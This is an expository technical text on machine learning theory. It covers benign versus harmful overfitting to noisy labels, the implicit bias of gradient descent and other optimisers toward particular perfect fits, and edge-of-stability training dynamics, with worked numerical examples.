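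In high dimensions, the network can correct its output on one example with little effect on others, as in the linear case. Its bias terms, the constants added inside each unit, make the output positive by default, and small corrections then fit the flipped examples. Kornowski and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign if $p$ is below some constant, the weights are close to the smallest possible, and the dimension exceeds roughly the square of the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, that is 2.5 billion input coordinates, whereas a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. A second theorem doesn't require nearly minimal weights, but it fixes the output weights, limits the noise more strictly as the network gets wider, and requires a much higher dimension.

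The proof also depends on the bias terms. Without them, a network with two hidden units overfits catastrophically if it fits even one flipped label. It gets at least half of all new inputs wrong, even though the correct label is the same for every input. Wider networks without bias terms can do better, but Kornowski and colleagues show that some of the candidate solutions still have an error close to one half.

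Their experiments are more encouraging than the theorems. With 500 or 2,000 examples and 1,000 hidden units, overfitting changed gradually from tempered to nearly benign as the dimension rose, well before the dimension reached the square of the number of examples. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made little difference. But when close to half the labels were flipped, the error stayed well above zero even in the highest dimensions they tried.

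The harm also depends on the strength of the signal. George and colleagues study inputs that combine a shared class direction with random noise, and train two-layer ReLU networks with the hinge loss, which is zero once an output is correct by a wide enough margin. Let $\gamma$ be the share of an input's squared length that comes from the signal. If $\gamma$ is much larger than $1/n$, the network never fits the flipped labels and predicts well. If $\gamma$ is somewhat smaller than $1/n$, the network fits every label and still predicts well. If it is smaller still, the network fits every label but predicts badly, even though a perfect classifier exists. The second, benign case also requires $\gamma$ to exceed about $\sqrt{\ln n/d}$, so it is possible only if $d$ is larger than about $n^2 \ln n$. For 1,000 examples, this means roughly 7 million dimensions, ignoring constants.

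*Deep lifts* (2026) bounds the error of networks drawn at random, rather than trained by gradient descent, when an adversary has corrupted some of the training labels. The bound shrinks to zero if the share of corrupted labels does. If that share stays constant, the bound levels off at a value proportional to the share and to the network's width, up to logarithmic factors. This is consistent with tempered overfitting but doesn't prove it, since the true error could be lower than the bound.

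### Narrow spikes instead of high dimension

*Mind the spikes* argues that the shape of the fitted function matters more than the dimension. Its first theorem assumes a fixed number of input coordinates, a smooth true function, Gaussian noise and a kernel of moderate smoothness. Suppose a function's training error is below the noise variance by a fixed fraction, and its norm is not many times larger than that of the minimum-norm interpolator. Then, with enough data, its excess risk is at least a constant share of the noise variance. A further theorem extends this to the tangent kernels of ReLU networks of any fixed depth, so very wide ReLU networks in the tangent-kernel regime cannot overfit benignly in fixed dimension. The result also applies when training stops slightly before an exact fit.

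The reason is similar to that in the one-dimensional example. A smooth function that passes through a wrong label is also wrong in a small region around it. Each region covers about $1/n$ of the input space, and there are about $n$ of them, so together they cover a constant share of the space as $n$ grows.

Much narrower spikes avoid this. The paper adds a second kernel to an ordinary one. The second kernel has height $\rho$ and falls to almost zero within a tiny distance, so the spike around one training input barely reaches any other. Fitting the labels exactly with the combined kernel gives nearly the same predictions on new inputs as ridge regression with the ordinary kernel and a penalty of $\rho$. With suitable choices of $\rho$ and the spike width, overfitting is benign in any fixed dimension, and the method can learn at almost the best possible rate.

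For a network, the spiky component of the activation function is a small ripple. In one experiment, each hidden unit applied

$$\max(x, 0) + 0.014\,\sin(100x + \pi/4)$$

instead of plain ReLU. With 20,000 hidden units and 15 noisy training points on a circle, the modified network fitted every label and predicted almost optimally, while the ReLU network overfitted harmfully. This is a proof of concept on a tiny problem. The theory behind it also concerns networks so wide that their kernels stay fixed during training.

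The two explanations are compatible. In the spiky-kernel theorem, the allowed spike width is about $n^{-2/d}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 examples, this is 0.001 in two dimensions but 0.87 in 100 dimensions. A fairly smooth function can more easily fit one point without disturbing the rest in high dimensions, whereas in low dimensions the spikes have to be built in deliberately.

### Attention models

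Transformers use attention, which takes a weighted average of the parts of the input, called tokens. They can therefore fit a wrong label in another way, by shifting attention to an irrelevant token that identifies the example. *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen after two steps of gradient descent.

In this setup, each input has one token that indicates the class and a few tokens of random noise. After the first step, the model classifies the correctly labelled examples but gets those with flipped labels wrong. The flipped examples now have the largest losses, so they dominate the second step. Attention then shifts towards the noise tokens in those examples and towards the class token in the others. A new input contains different noise, so its prediction depends mainly on the class token. In an experiment with 200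 examples, 40,000 dimensions and 5% flipped labels, the model fitted every training label after two steps and still predicted well on new inputs. With a smaller step size, this took about 150 steps.

The theorem requires a small share of flipped labels, a fixed number of tokens, a carefully chosen step size, and again a dimension above roughly the square of the number of examples, $n$. It also requires a signal-to-noise ratio of at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$, where the ratio is the length of the class token divided by that of a noise token. Magen and colleagues prove that this threshold is tight for max-margin solutions. When the ratio is well below it and each input has two tokens, a max-margin solution fits every training label but has an error of at least 1/16 on clean data. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses a condition of the same form for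 models trained on deliberately altered inputs. *Understanding Generalization in Transformers* (2025) also finds that the signal-to-noise ratio separates benign from harmful overfitting in a two-layer transformer.

Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, seem to contradict that threshold. They prove benign overfitting when the ratio is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, while above it the model can predict well without fitting the flipped labels. The results probably differ because Sakamoto and Sato train only the attention weights and keep an output layer that already separates the classes, whereas Magen and colleagues train both parts. The model also fits the training data fairly early but predicts well only later, and the time it needs to learn the signal grows exponentially as the signal weakens.

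Sakamoto and Sato also retrained the last attention layer of pretrained image and language models on datasets with 10% label noise. On handwritten digits, the training loss stayed near zero and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000. On news articles sorted by topic, the model also fitted the labels, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% because the larger sample contained more wrong labels. These training sets are too small to show what accuracy would approach as the sample grows, but they show that fitting noise can harm the same kind of model more on one task than on another.

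A transformer can also fit noisy labels without changing its weights, when they appear among the examples in its prompt. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) reports models that reproduced the labels in their prompts when 40% were flipped, yet classified new, cleanly labelled inputs perfectly. When the classes were too close together, the models neither reproduced the labels nor predicted well. These results concern overfitting to the prompt, so they don't show how much wrong labels harm a network during training.

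### The optimiser can reverse the result

The harm from fitting noise can depend heavily on the optimiser, even when the data and model are the same. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with an idealised version of Muon that moves the weights by the same amount in every direction present in the gradient matrix. Each input is a matrix containing a pattern shared by its class and a mark unique to that example, like one altered pixel in a picture. The marks are unrelated to the class, but a linear classifier can use them to fit wrong labels.

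The training set had 100 examples, each with a 45% chance of a flipped label. When the marks all shared one direction, as if the altered pixels were all in the same column, idealised Muon predicted almost perfectly and gradient descent did little better than chance. When the marks varied in every direction, gradient descent predicted much better. In both cases, both methods fitted all the labels after one step.

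Early stopping can help even after a model fits its training data perfectly. Braun and colleagues prove that the first step of idealised Muon can fit every label and predict well, while further training leads to a worse classifier. The model is linear and its inputs are artificial, so the result doesn't show which optimiser is better for a deep network. It does show that the data alone don't determine whether overfitting is benign.

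### Good predictions are not free predictions

The claim that networks generalise despite interpolation is different from the claim that interpolation does no harm. If a network fits 10% flipped labels and then gets about 90% of clean test pictures right, that result supports the first claim and contradicts the second. Evidence for the first comes from many architectures and datasets, and from kernels and nearest neighbours. Support for the second is much narrower, and comes mostly from proofs that require extremely high dimensions, specially designed functions or a suitable signal strength, and from small experiments on artificial data.

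Studies without label noise can't settle the second claim. Magen and colleagues make this objection to an earlier analysis of a two-layer transformer, since a perfect fit to correct labels need not conflict with good prediction at all. (Fitting rare but correctly labelled examples can even lower test error, which is a separate effect.)

The harm from fitting noise is also easy to miss on clean benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. If about half a percent of the training labels are wrong and these mistakes do as much harm as random flips, a slope of one implies that fitting them adds only about half a percentage point to the test error. With 20% wrong labels, the same slope implies an increase of 20 points, much of which early stopping could avoid.

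## Which perfect fit gradient descent selects

Much of the theory of benign overfitting concerns the minimum-norm interpolator in regression and the max-margin classifier in classification. The training loss has no term that favours a small norm or a large margin. These preferences come from how gradient descent updates the parameters, and another optimiser, or another parameterisation of the same model, can lead to a different perfect fit. Researchers can often prove exactly which fit training reaches for linear models, but only in special cases for ReLU networks.

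### One equation, three answers

Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, the input (1, 2) with label 5. An exact fit requires

$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5.$$

When gradient descent on the squared loss starts from (0, 0), the second weight always moves twice as far as the first, because the slope for each weight is double the current error times the matching input. The weights therefore stay on the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), and the only exact fit on that line is (1, 2).

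Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of its slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. Here both weights rise together until they reach (5/3, 5/3).

The third method also uses gradient descent, but with each weight expressed as a difference of squares, $w_i = u_i^2 - v_i^2$. This is a two-layer diagonal linear network, in which each input connects only to its own hidden units. It can make the same predictions as the original model, but gradient descent that starts very close to zero now ends very close to (0, 2.5).

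| Training method | Weights | Euclidean length | Sum of absolute weights | Largest weight | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Gradient descent, diagonal network | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three fit the data perfectly, and each minimises a different norm. They give different predictions for the new input (1, 0).

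### Why the shortest fit comes out

The argument for gradient descent works for any number of examples. The slopes are a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by a number that depends on the error on that example. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of the training inputs. Any other exact fit gives the same outputs on those inputs, so the difference between the two fits is perpendicular to every training input. It is then also perpendicular to the fit that gradient descent found, which is a combination of those inputs. By Pythagoras' theorem, the other fit is longer.

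Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, point out that SGD, momentum and the step size don't change this result, as long as training reaches an exact fit. The result does depend on the starting point, because gradient descent ends at the exact fit nearest to where it began. In the example, starting at (3, 0) leads to (3.4, 0.8).

Other optimisers can select a different exact fit. Mirror descent applies the gradient steps to transformed weights. If the transformation is the logarithm, starting at (1, 1) leads to about (1.35, 1.82), which is again the nearest exact fit, but under a different measure of distance. When Gunasekar and colleagues added momentum directly to the weights, the endpoint depended on the momentum settings.

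Steepest descent takes the step that lowers the loss fastest relative to the step's size, under a chosen norm. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length as the norm, and sign descent uses the size of the largest weight. Steepest descent doesn't always find the exact fit that is smallest in its chosen norm, although sign descent does in the table. Gunasekar and colleagues found a counterexample with two training examples and three weights, which holds even with infinitely small steps. According to *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023), gradient descent is the only steepest descent method known to select a solution that doesn't depend on the step size in both regression and classification.

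### Diagonal networks and the size of the starting weights

In the diagonal network, the slope for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i$ itself, so the parameters grow exponentially, like money earning compound interest. If they all start at $\alpha$ and the steps are very small, the weights at any moment are

$$w_1 = \alpha^2(e^{2s} - e^{-2s}), \qquad w_2 = \alpha^2(e^{4s} - e^{-4s}),$$

where $s$ rises from zero until the model fits the label. If $\alpha$ is tiny, $s$ has to become large before either weight is noticeable, and by then the second is far ahead. If $\alpha$ is large, a small $s$ is enough. Over such a short range the exponentials are almost straight lines, which brings back the 1-to-2 ratio of ordinary gradient descent.

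| Starting value $\alpha$ | Final weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) |
| 0.1 | (0.16, 2.42) |
| 0.01 | (0.02, 2.49) |

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the exact quantity that this model minimises. Among all exact fits, it selects the one with the smallest value of

$$\sum_i q\!\left(\frac{w_i}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4+z^2} + z\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2}.$$

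For small $z$, $q(z)$ is about $z^2/4$, so gradient descent from a large initialisation favours a small sum of squared weights. For large $z$, $q(z)$ grows only slightly faster than $|z|$, so a tiny initialisation favours a small sum of absolute weights. The large-initialisation case corresponds to the fixed-kernel regime of very wide networks. No kernel can reproduce the bias towards a small sum of absolute weights.

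Woodworth and colleagues explain that the number of examples needed to predict well depends on which perfect fit is chosen. For the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights, it is proportional to the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features. For the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, it is proportional to the total. If only 5 of 10,000 features affect the label, these are about 46 and 10,000 examples, up to constant factors. With a few hundred examples, training from either small or large starting weights leads to a perfect fit, but only the fit reached from small weights predicts well.

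How small the start must be depends on the data. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) proved that, in a two-layer diagonal network, the distance between the fit gradient descent reaches and the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights shrinks in proportion to $(\alpha^2)^{1-\varrho}$. Here $\varrho$ is a number from 0 up to 1 that depends on the training set. In the example $\varrho$ is one half, so making $\alpha$ ten times smaller also makes the first weight about ten times smaller in the last two rows. In the paper's simulations with noisy labels, $\varrho$ was very close to 1, so a smaller start barely helped. With three or more layers, the distance falls in direct proportion to the starting scale whatever the value of $\varrho$. Deeper networks also did better in those simulations.

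The relative size of the layers' initial weights also affects which solution gradient descent selects. A standard diagonal network multiplies an input weight by an output weight for each unit. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that if these weights start at very different sizes, the network can end near the kernel solution even when the overall scale of the initialisation is very small.

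The pattern of connections also affects which fit gradient descent selects. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reports that a fully connected two-layer linear network, started near zero, ends at the fit with the shortest Euclidean length, which in the example would again be (1, 2). The preference for few non-zero weights therefore comes from the diagonal structure, not from depth alone.

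### Classification and the max-margin direction

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the output times the label (+1 or −1). This loss never reaches zero. Once a linear model classifies every training example correctly, doubling its weights doubles every $m$ and lowers the loss, so gradient descent keeps increasing the weights without limit. The weights never settle on final values, but the predicted classes depend only on their direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier from any starting point, if the step size is small enough.

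The reason lies in the exponential. When $m$ is large, an example pulls on the weights with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. An example with $m = 10$ then pulls about 22,000 times as hard as one with $m = 20$. As the weights grow, these ratios become more extreme, until only the examples nearest the boundary, the support vectors, have any noticeable effect. The direction ends up as a combination of those examples with non-negative coefficients, which is the condition that defines the max-margin classifier. (Since the limit depends only on where these examples lie, giving some training examples more weight in the loss doesn't change it, which matters for minority groups.)

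A small example shows why the process is so slow. Let the training set be (1, 0) with label +1 and (−2, −3) with label −1. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), because the second example is already further from that boundary than the first. Use the loss $e^{-m}$, which behaves like the logistic loss for large $m$, and start from zero with very small steps:

1. Early on, both examples pull, so $w_2$ rises as well as $w_1$.
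2. The second example soon stops mattering, and $w_2$ levels off at about 0.68.
3. From then on, $w_1$ grows at a rate of about $e^{-w_1}$. A quantity that grows this way is approximately $\log t$ after training time $t$.

The error in direction never disappears, but it becomes small compared with $w_1$. After a million units of training time, $w_1$ is about 14 and the direction is off by 2.8 degrees. Halving that angle takes a trillion units. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$, so it is already tiny when the direction still has some way to turn.

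Nacson, Lee and Gunasekar (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, show that for linear models with the exponential loss, larger steps that offset the vanishing gradients reduce the gap in the margin to about $\log t/\sqrt{t}$. They also show that if the tail of the loss falls too slowly, as a power of $m$ does, the direction need not tend to the max-margin classifier.

Gradient descent can generalise well even when its direction converges slowly. Vardi describes a proof by Shamir that it achieves a large enough margin on enough of the training examples to predict well long before the direction has converged.

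Soudry and colleagues used the theory to explain a pattern that looks like overfitting. When they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between 50 and 4,000 passes through the data, while its loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18. Growing weights make the outputs larger, including the wrong ones, so each remaining mistake adds more to the loss. They recommend watching the error rather than the loss when deciding whether to stop. But most of the improvement in error came before the network had fitted the training set. By pass 400, when the training error was 0.07%, the held-out error was already 9.1%, so the long phase of growing margins contributed little here.

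The solutions that other optimisers reach are also easier to predict in classification than in regression. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, with the exponential loss, steepest descent under any norm reaches the largest margin as measured by that norm, wherever it starts and whatever the step size, as long as the steps are small enough. The equivalent result fails in regression. AdaBoost, an older method that combines many weak classifiers, is a special case of steepest descent that changes one weight at a time. With small steps, it maximises the margin relative to the sum of absolute weights.

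### What a KKT point guarantees

Many neural networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first layer, with $L$ equal to the number of layers. For a homogeneous network, the natural margin is the smallest $m$ in the training set divided by the $L$-th power of the weight vector's length.

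Lyu and Li (2019) prove in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that a slightly smoothed version of the margin never falls once the total logistic loss drops below $\log 2$. A single wrong answer would contribute at least that much loss, so by then every training example is correct. The proof covers ReLU networks only if the steps are infinitely small, because with ordinary steps it requires a smooth network. In an experiment on MNIST, the margin kept rising for 10,000 passes through the data. Increasing the step size as the loss fell drove the loss below $10^{-800}$, and the margin grew about seven times larger.

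Lyu and Li also prove that any direction the weights settle into is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the margin problem, which is to find the shortest weight vector that gives every training example an $m$ of at least 1. Ji and Telgarsky later proved that the direction does settle. *Implicit Regularization and Benign Overfitting for Neural Networks in High Dimensions* (Frei, 2023) combines the two results in a single theorem.

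At a KKT point, no tiny change shortens the weights while keeping all the margins, to first order. This resembles finding a point where a curve is flat, which may be the bottom of a valley or only a ledge. Consider a diagonal network with the output

$$u_1v_1x_1 + u_2v_2x_2$$

and one training example, (1, 2) with label +1. Setting $u_1 = v_1 = 1$ and the rest to zero gives $m = 1$ with a squared length of 2. This is a KKT point. But $u_2 = v_2 = 0.71$ with the rest at zero also gives $m = 1$, with a squared length of only 1. The first solution isn't even the best in its own neighbourhood, since moving a little weight to the second input shortens it. Gradient descent can still end there. If $u_2$ and $v_2$ start at exactly zero, their slopes are zero and they never move.

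A random start would avoid this trap, but the theorem alone does not rule out others like it. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) identifies a case where a KKT point is at least a local optimum. It does this by turning the problem into a convex one, in which every KKT point is a global optimum. Vardi notes that researchers still understand little about non-homogeneous networks, such as ResNets.

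These results describe training that continues forever, which can also be misleading. In deep diagonal networks for classification, training eventually tends towards solutions with few non-zero weights, whatever the scale of the initial weights. But Vardi reports that if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as $10^{-10}$, a large enough initial scale still gives roughly the Euclidean max-margin solution. The initial scale therefore matters in practice even when it doesn't affect the infinite-time limit.

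### Matrix factorisation and the limits of norms

Suppose we know some entries of a large table, such as viewers' ratings of films, and want to fill in the rest. We can write the table as a product of two square matrices, $W = W_2W_1$, and train both by gradient descent until the product matches the known entries. The matrices are full-sized, so their product can be any table. This makes the problem a simple model of an overparameterised two-layer network.

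In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues noticed that this procedure tends to find matrices with a small nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions. They conjectured that gradient descent finds the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm if it starts close enough to zero and takes small enough steps. This would be the matrix version of the diagonal network's bias towards a small sum of absolute weights. They proved the conjecture for measurements whose matrices commute, meaning that multiplying them in any order gives the same result.

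Arora and colleagues argued in 2019 that low rank describes gradient descent's implicit bias better than a small norm does, especially for products of three or more matrices. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, so a low-rank table depends on only a few underlying patterns, such as a taste for comedies. Larger singular values grow faster during training, much as in the diagonal network, and adding layers increases the difference in growth rates.

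A counterexample from 2020 by Razin and Cohen, which Vardi discusses in his survey, separates the two explanations. It has only one unknown entry:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} x & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every standard norm is smallest at $x = 0$, where the nuclear norm is 2. Gradient descent can instead send $x$ to infinity. If training takes infinitely small steps from a suitably balanced start, the determinant of the product, $w_{11}w_{22} - w_{12}w_{21}$, cannot change sign. If it starts positive, $w_{11}w_{22}$ must stay larger than $w_{12}w_{21}$, which approaches 1. Since $w_{22}$ approaches 0, $w_{11}$, the entry $x$, must grow without limit.

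No exact fit here has rank one, because its determinant is always −1, but the fit gets closer to rank one as $x$ grows. At $x = 0$ both singular values are 1, and at $x = 10$ they are about 10.1 and 0.1. So training moves towards low rank while every norm grows. Vardi reports that a later analysis formally refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture and found evidence that, when it starts from infinitely small values, gradient descent matches a simple procedure that builds up the rank step by step. That procedure would describe how gradient descent reaches the final table, but nobody has found a single quantity that the table minimises.

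The bias toward low rank doesn't reliably extend to nonlinear networks. According to Vardi, two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss on small datasets show no general bias toward low-rank weight matrices.

### ReLU networks with squared loss

For a single neuron whose output always rises with its input, gradient descent on squared loss still ends at the exact fit nearest to its starting point. This result fails for a ReLU neuron because it outputs zero for all negative inputs. Vardi and Shamir proved that no fixed penalty on the weights describes which exact fit a single ReLU neuron reaches from zero, apart from a trivial penalty that treats all non-zero weights alike. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* that the counterexample needs only three data points with three features.

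The difficulty is that an example stops affecting the neuron's weights when the neuron outputs zero on it. The example may change the weights for a while and then stop, leaving an effect that the final fit doesn't explain. A weaker result still holds. If training starts with all weights at zero and reaches an exact fit, the final weight vector is at most twice as long as the shortest one that fits the data exactly.

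At the opposite extreme, Boursier and colleagues proved that two-layer ReLU networks do reach the shortest weights if the training inputs are exactly perpendicular, under certain conditions on the start. Lai and colleagues study the case in between, with random inputs in so many dimensions that they are nearly perpendicular. Their networks have one or two ReLU neurons and ordinary, though small, steps. With high probability, the set of examples that affect each neuron settles early in training, after which the problem is close to a linear one. The final weights then differ from the shortest solution by a distance proportional to

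$$\sqrt{n/T},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $T$ is the total variance of the inputs.

They describe the two solutions as very close but not identical. With 100 examples and a million features of variance 1, the distance between them is about 0.01, up to constants. But a typical input has a length of about 1,000, so the shortest weights that fit labels of ordinary size also have a length of roughly 0.01 to 0.1. For fixed label sizes, the gap and the shortest solution shrink at the same rate. The result therefore identifies where training ends, but the gap is not negligible relative to the length of the shortest solution. Like the earlier proofs for ReLU networks, the result requires the effective number of dimensions to exceed a multiple of $n^2$.

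### Adam, Muon and spectral descent

Adam divides each slope by a measure of its recent size, so small and large slopes produce steps of similar length. This brings it closer to sign descent. Soudry and colleagues trained one linear classifier with gradient descent and another with Adam, on points whose second coordinate they had multiplied by 20. After two million passes through the data, both classified every training point correctly, but only the gradient descent classifier pointed in the Euclidean max-margin direction.

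AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam, divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared gradients since the first step. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that this sum stays finite in linear classification with the exponential loss. The first few steps therefore have a lasting effect, and the final direction of the weights can depend on their starting values and the step size.

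Spectral descent, the idealised Muon described earlier, does to the singular values of each step what sign descent does to individual weights. The opening example has an exact matrix counterpart, in which the label is 5 and the input is diag(1, 2), the 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent from zero ends at diag(1, 2), spectral descent ends at diag(5/3, 5/3), and a product of two matrices started near zero ends close to the rank-one matrix diag(0, 2.5).

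According to Braun and colleagues, Fan and colleagues (2025) proved that spectral descent on separable data achieves the largest margin relative to the spectral norm (the largest singular value). More than one classifier can have this margin. For example, if the only training input is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0, then a diagonal weight matrix with entries 1 and $t$ has the largest possible margin for every $t$ between −1 and 1. These classifiers can give different labels to inputs whose second diagonal entry isn't zero.

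To find out which perfect fit training selects, Braun and colleagues tracked how each example's influence changes over time. They used the inputs from the earlier altered-pixel experiment, each with its own mark. If the marks are exactly perpendicular, every step adds the same amount to the part of the weights that memorises them, while the part that detects the class pattern stops growing. In the limit, the classifier contains only memorised marks and does no better than chance.

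Random marks are only nearly perpendicular, and their tiny correlations keep a small amount of the class pattern in the final direction. This amount shrinks as the dimension grows, but for a signal of moderate strength it is enough to make the test error fall exponentially with the number of examples. Assuming that the marks are exactly perpendicular therefore reverses the conclusion about prediction.

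### From the selected fit to its predictions

A theorem can identify which fit gradient descent selects without assuming that this fit is the right one. The selected fit depends on the units of the features. If we measure the second input in units half as large, the example (1, 2) becomes (1, 4), and gradient descent from zero gives weights of about (0.29, 1.18). In the original units, these weights are (0.29, 2.35) instead of (1, 2). The data contain the same information, and each set of weights is the shortest fit in its own units. Whether either predicts well depends on how the scale of each feature relates to its importance.

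The choice of weights can also have little effect on generalisation, because different weights may compute the same function. Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, study networks whose units square their inputs, trained on a fresh example at every step. Because a quantity stays constant during training, the networks reach the perfect solution nearest to their starting weights. All the perfect solutions have zero error on the whole population of inputs, so they make the same predictions and have the same test error.

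Explaining why the selected solution predicts well requires a second theorem that bounds its test error under assumptions about the data. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) proves such a bound for the linear max-margin classifier, then uses the result of Soudry and colleagues to extend it to logistic regression trained by gradient descent. Margin-based bounds could do the same for deep networks, but Vardi considers it unclear whether they are tight enough to explain results at realistic sample sizes.

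Frei presents a case where both steps work for a nonlinear network. It is the case mentioned earlier in which a two-layer network trained on nearly perpendicular inputs is equivalent to a linear classifier. The units are leaky ReLUs, which let a fraction of negative inputs through, and the inputs are similar in length. The equivalence holds at every KKT point of the margin problem, and the linear classifier combines all the training examples with coefficients of comparable size. The proof never needs the true maximum margin, so the weakness of KKT points does no harm. For two opposing clusters with a small enough share $p$ of flipped labels, any classifier of this form fits all the labels, and its error on equally noisy test labels is at most

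$$p + e^{-n\|\mu\|^4/(Cd)},$$

where $\mu$ is the centre of one cluster, $d$ is the number of input coordinates and $C$ is a constant. The number of weights in the network doesn't appear in this bound, but $d$ must be larger than about $n^2$, and the clusters must be far enough apart for the second term to vanish.

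## Flat minima, step size and long training

Most theorems about which perfect fit gradient descent selects assume very small steps and gradients computed from the whole training set. Practitioners usually take large steps, use small random batches, and often keep training after the network has fitted its data. Each of these choices can change which fit they get. One popular explanation of why large, noisy steps help is that they lead to flat minima, where the loss stays low if the weights change a little, and that networks at flat minima predict better on new data.

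### Why large steps rule out sharp minima

Near a minimum, the loss as a function of one weight looks like $\tfrac{1}{2}aw^2$, where $w$ is the distance from the minimum and $a$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is $aw$, so a step of size $s$ replaces $w$ with

$$w - saw = (1 - sa)\,w.$$

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the curvature is 20. A step size of 0.09 multiplies the weight $w$ by −0.8 at each step, so $w$ jumps back and forth across the minimum but gets closer to it. A step size of 0.11 multiplies $w$ by −1.2, so the jumps grow. The weight can settle only if the curvature is below $2/s$, where $s$ is the step size.

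With many weights, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. Sharpness is the largest curvature across all directions, and gradient descent with step size $s$ can settle at a minimum only if the sharpness there is below $2/s$.

When the step size is too large for a sharp minimum, gradient descent can move to a flatter one, as in this example of a network with one ReLU unit and two weights. Its output is $v\max(ux, 0)$, the only training example is the input 1 with label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. With $u$ positive, every pair with $uv = 1$ is a perfect fit, and its sharpness is $u^2 + v^2$. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent can settle only at a fit whose sharpness is below 10. If it starts at $(u, v) = (4, 0.3)$, near a perfect fit with sharpness 16, the error alternates in sign and its size grows from 0.2 to 5.7 in five steps. These swings also bring the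 two weights closer in size, which lowers the sharpness, and training settles at about (0.75, 1.33), where the sharpness is 2.3. With tiny steps, it would have stopped near (4, 0.25).

### The edge of stability

Cohen and colleagues trained many kinds of networks with slopes computed from the full training set. The sharpness usually rose until it reached $2/s$, then hovered at or just above that value. The weights started to oscillate, as they do on a quadratic when the step size is too large, and the loss jumped up and down but kept falling over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through training, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new limit.

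Training can avoid this regime, but only very slowly. When one image classifier was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the sharpness below the limit throughout would require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a step size of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the network finished training in 329 steps.

Very wide networks, however, sharpen less, and with the usual classification loss, sharpness tends to fall late in training as the margins grow. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness affects generalisation.

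Later work tried to explain why training doesn't diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, derive a negative feedback loop. The two-weight network has a simple version, in which oscillations lower the sharpness and the lower sharpness ends the oscillations. But the sharpness overshoots and ends far below the limit of $2/s$. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that simple models often do this, and construct a function for which the sharpness provably ends just below $2/s$. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) models the average path through the oscillations and predicts where training goes in the long run. This path can feasibly be computed only for small networks, and it gets less accurate as the step size grows.

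With random batches, the sharpness of the full training loss doesn't settle at a predictable value, although larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, hovers around $2/s$ whatever the batch size. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation of why the full-batch sharpness then stays below $2/s$. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that an oscillating loss is not enough to identify this regime, because random batches can make the loss oscillate for other reasons.

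### Small batches and flat minima

The limit on sharpness explains why large steps avoid the sharpest minima. The flat-minima argument also assumes that the noise in small batches pushes training towards flat regions, and that solutions there generalise better. Perhaps they do so because the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, and a small shift raises the loss only slightly where it is flat.

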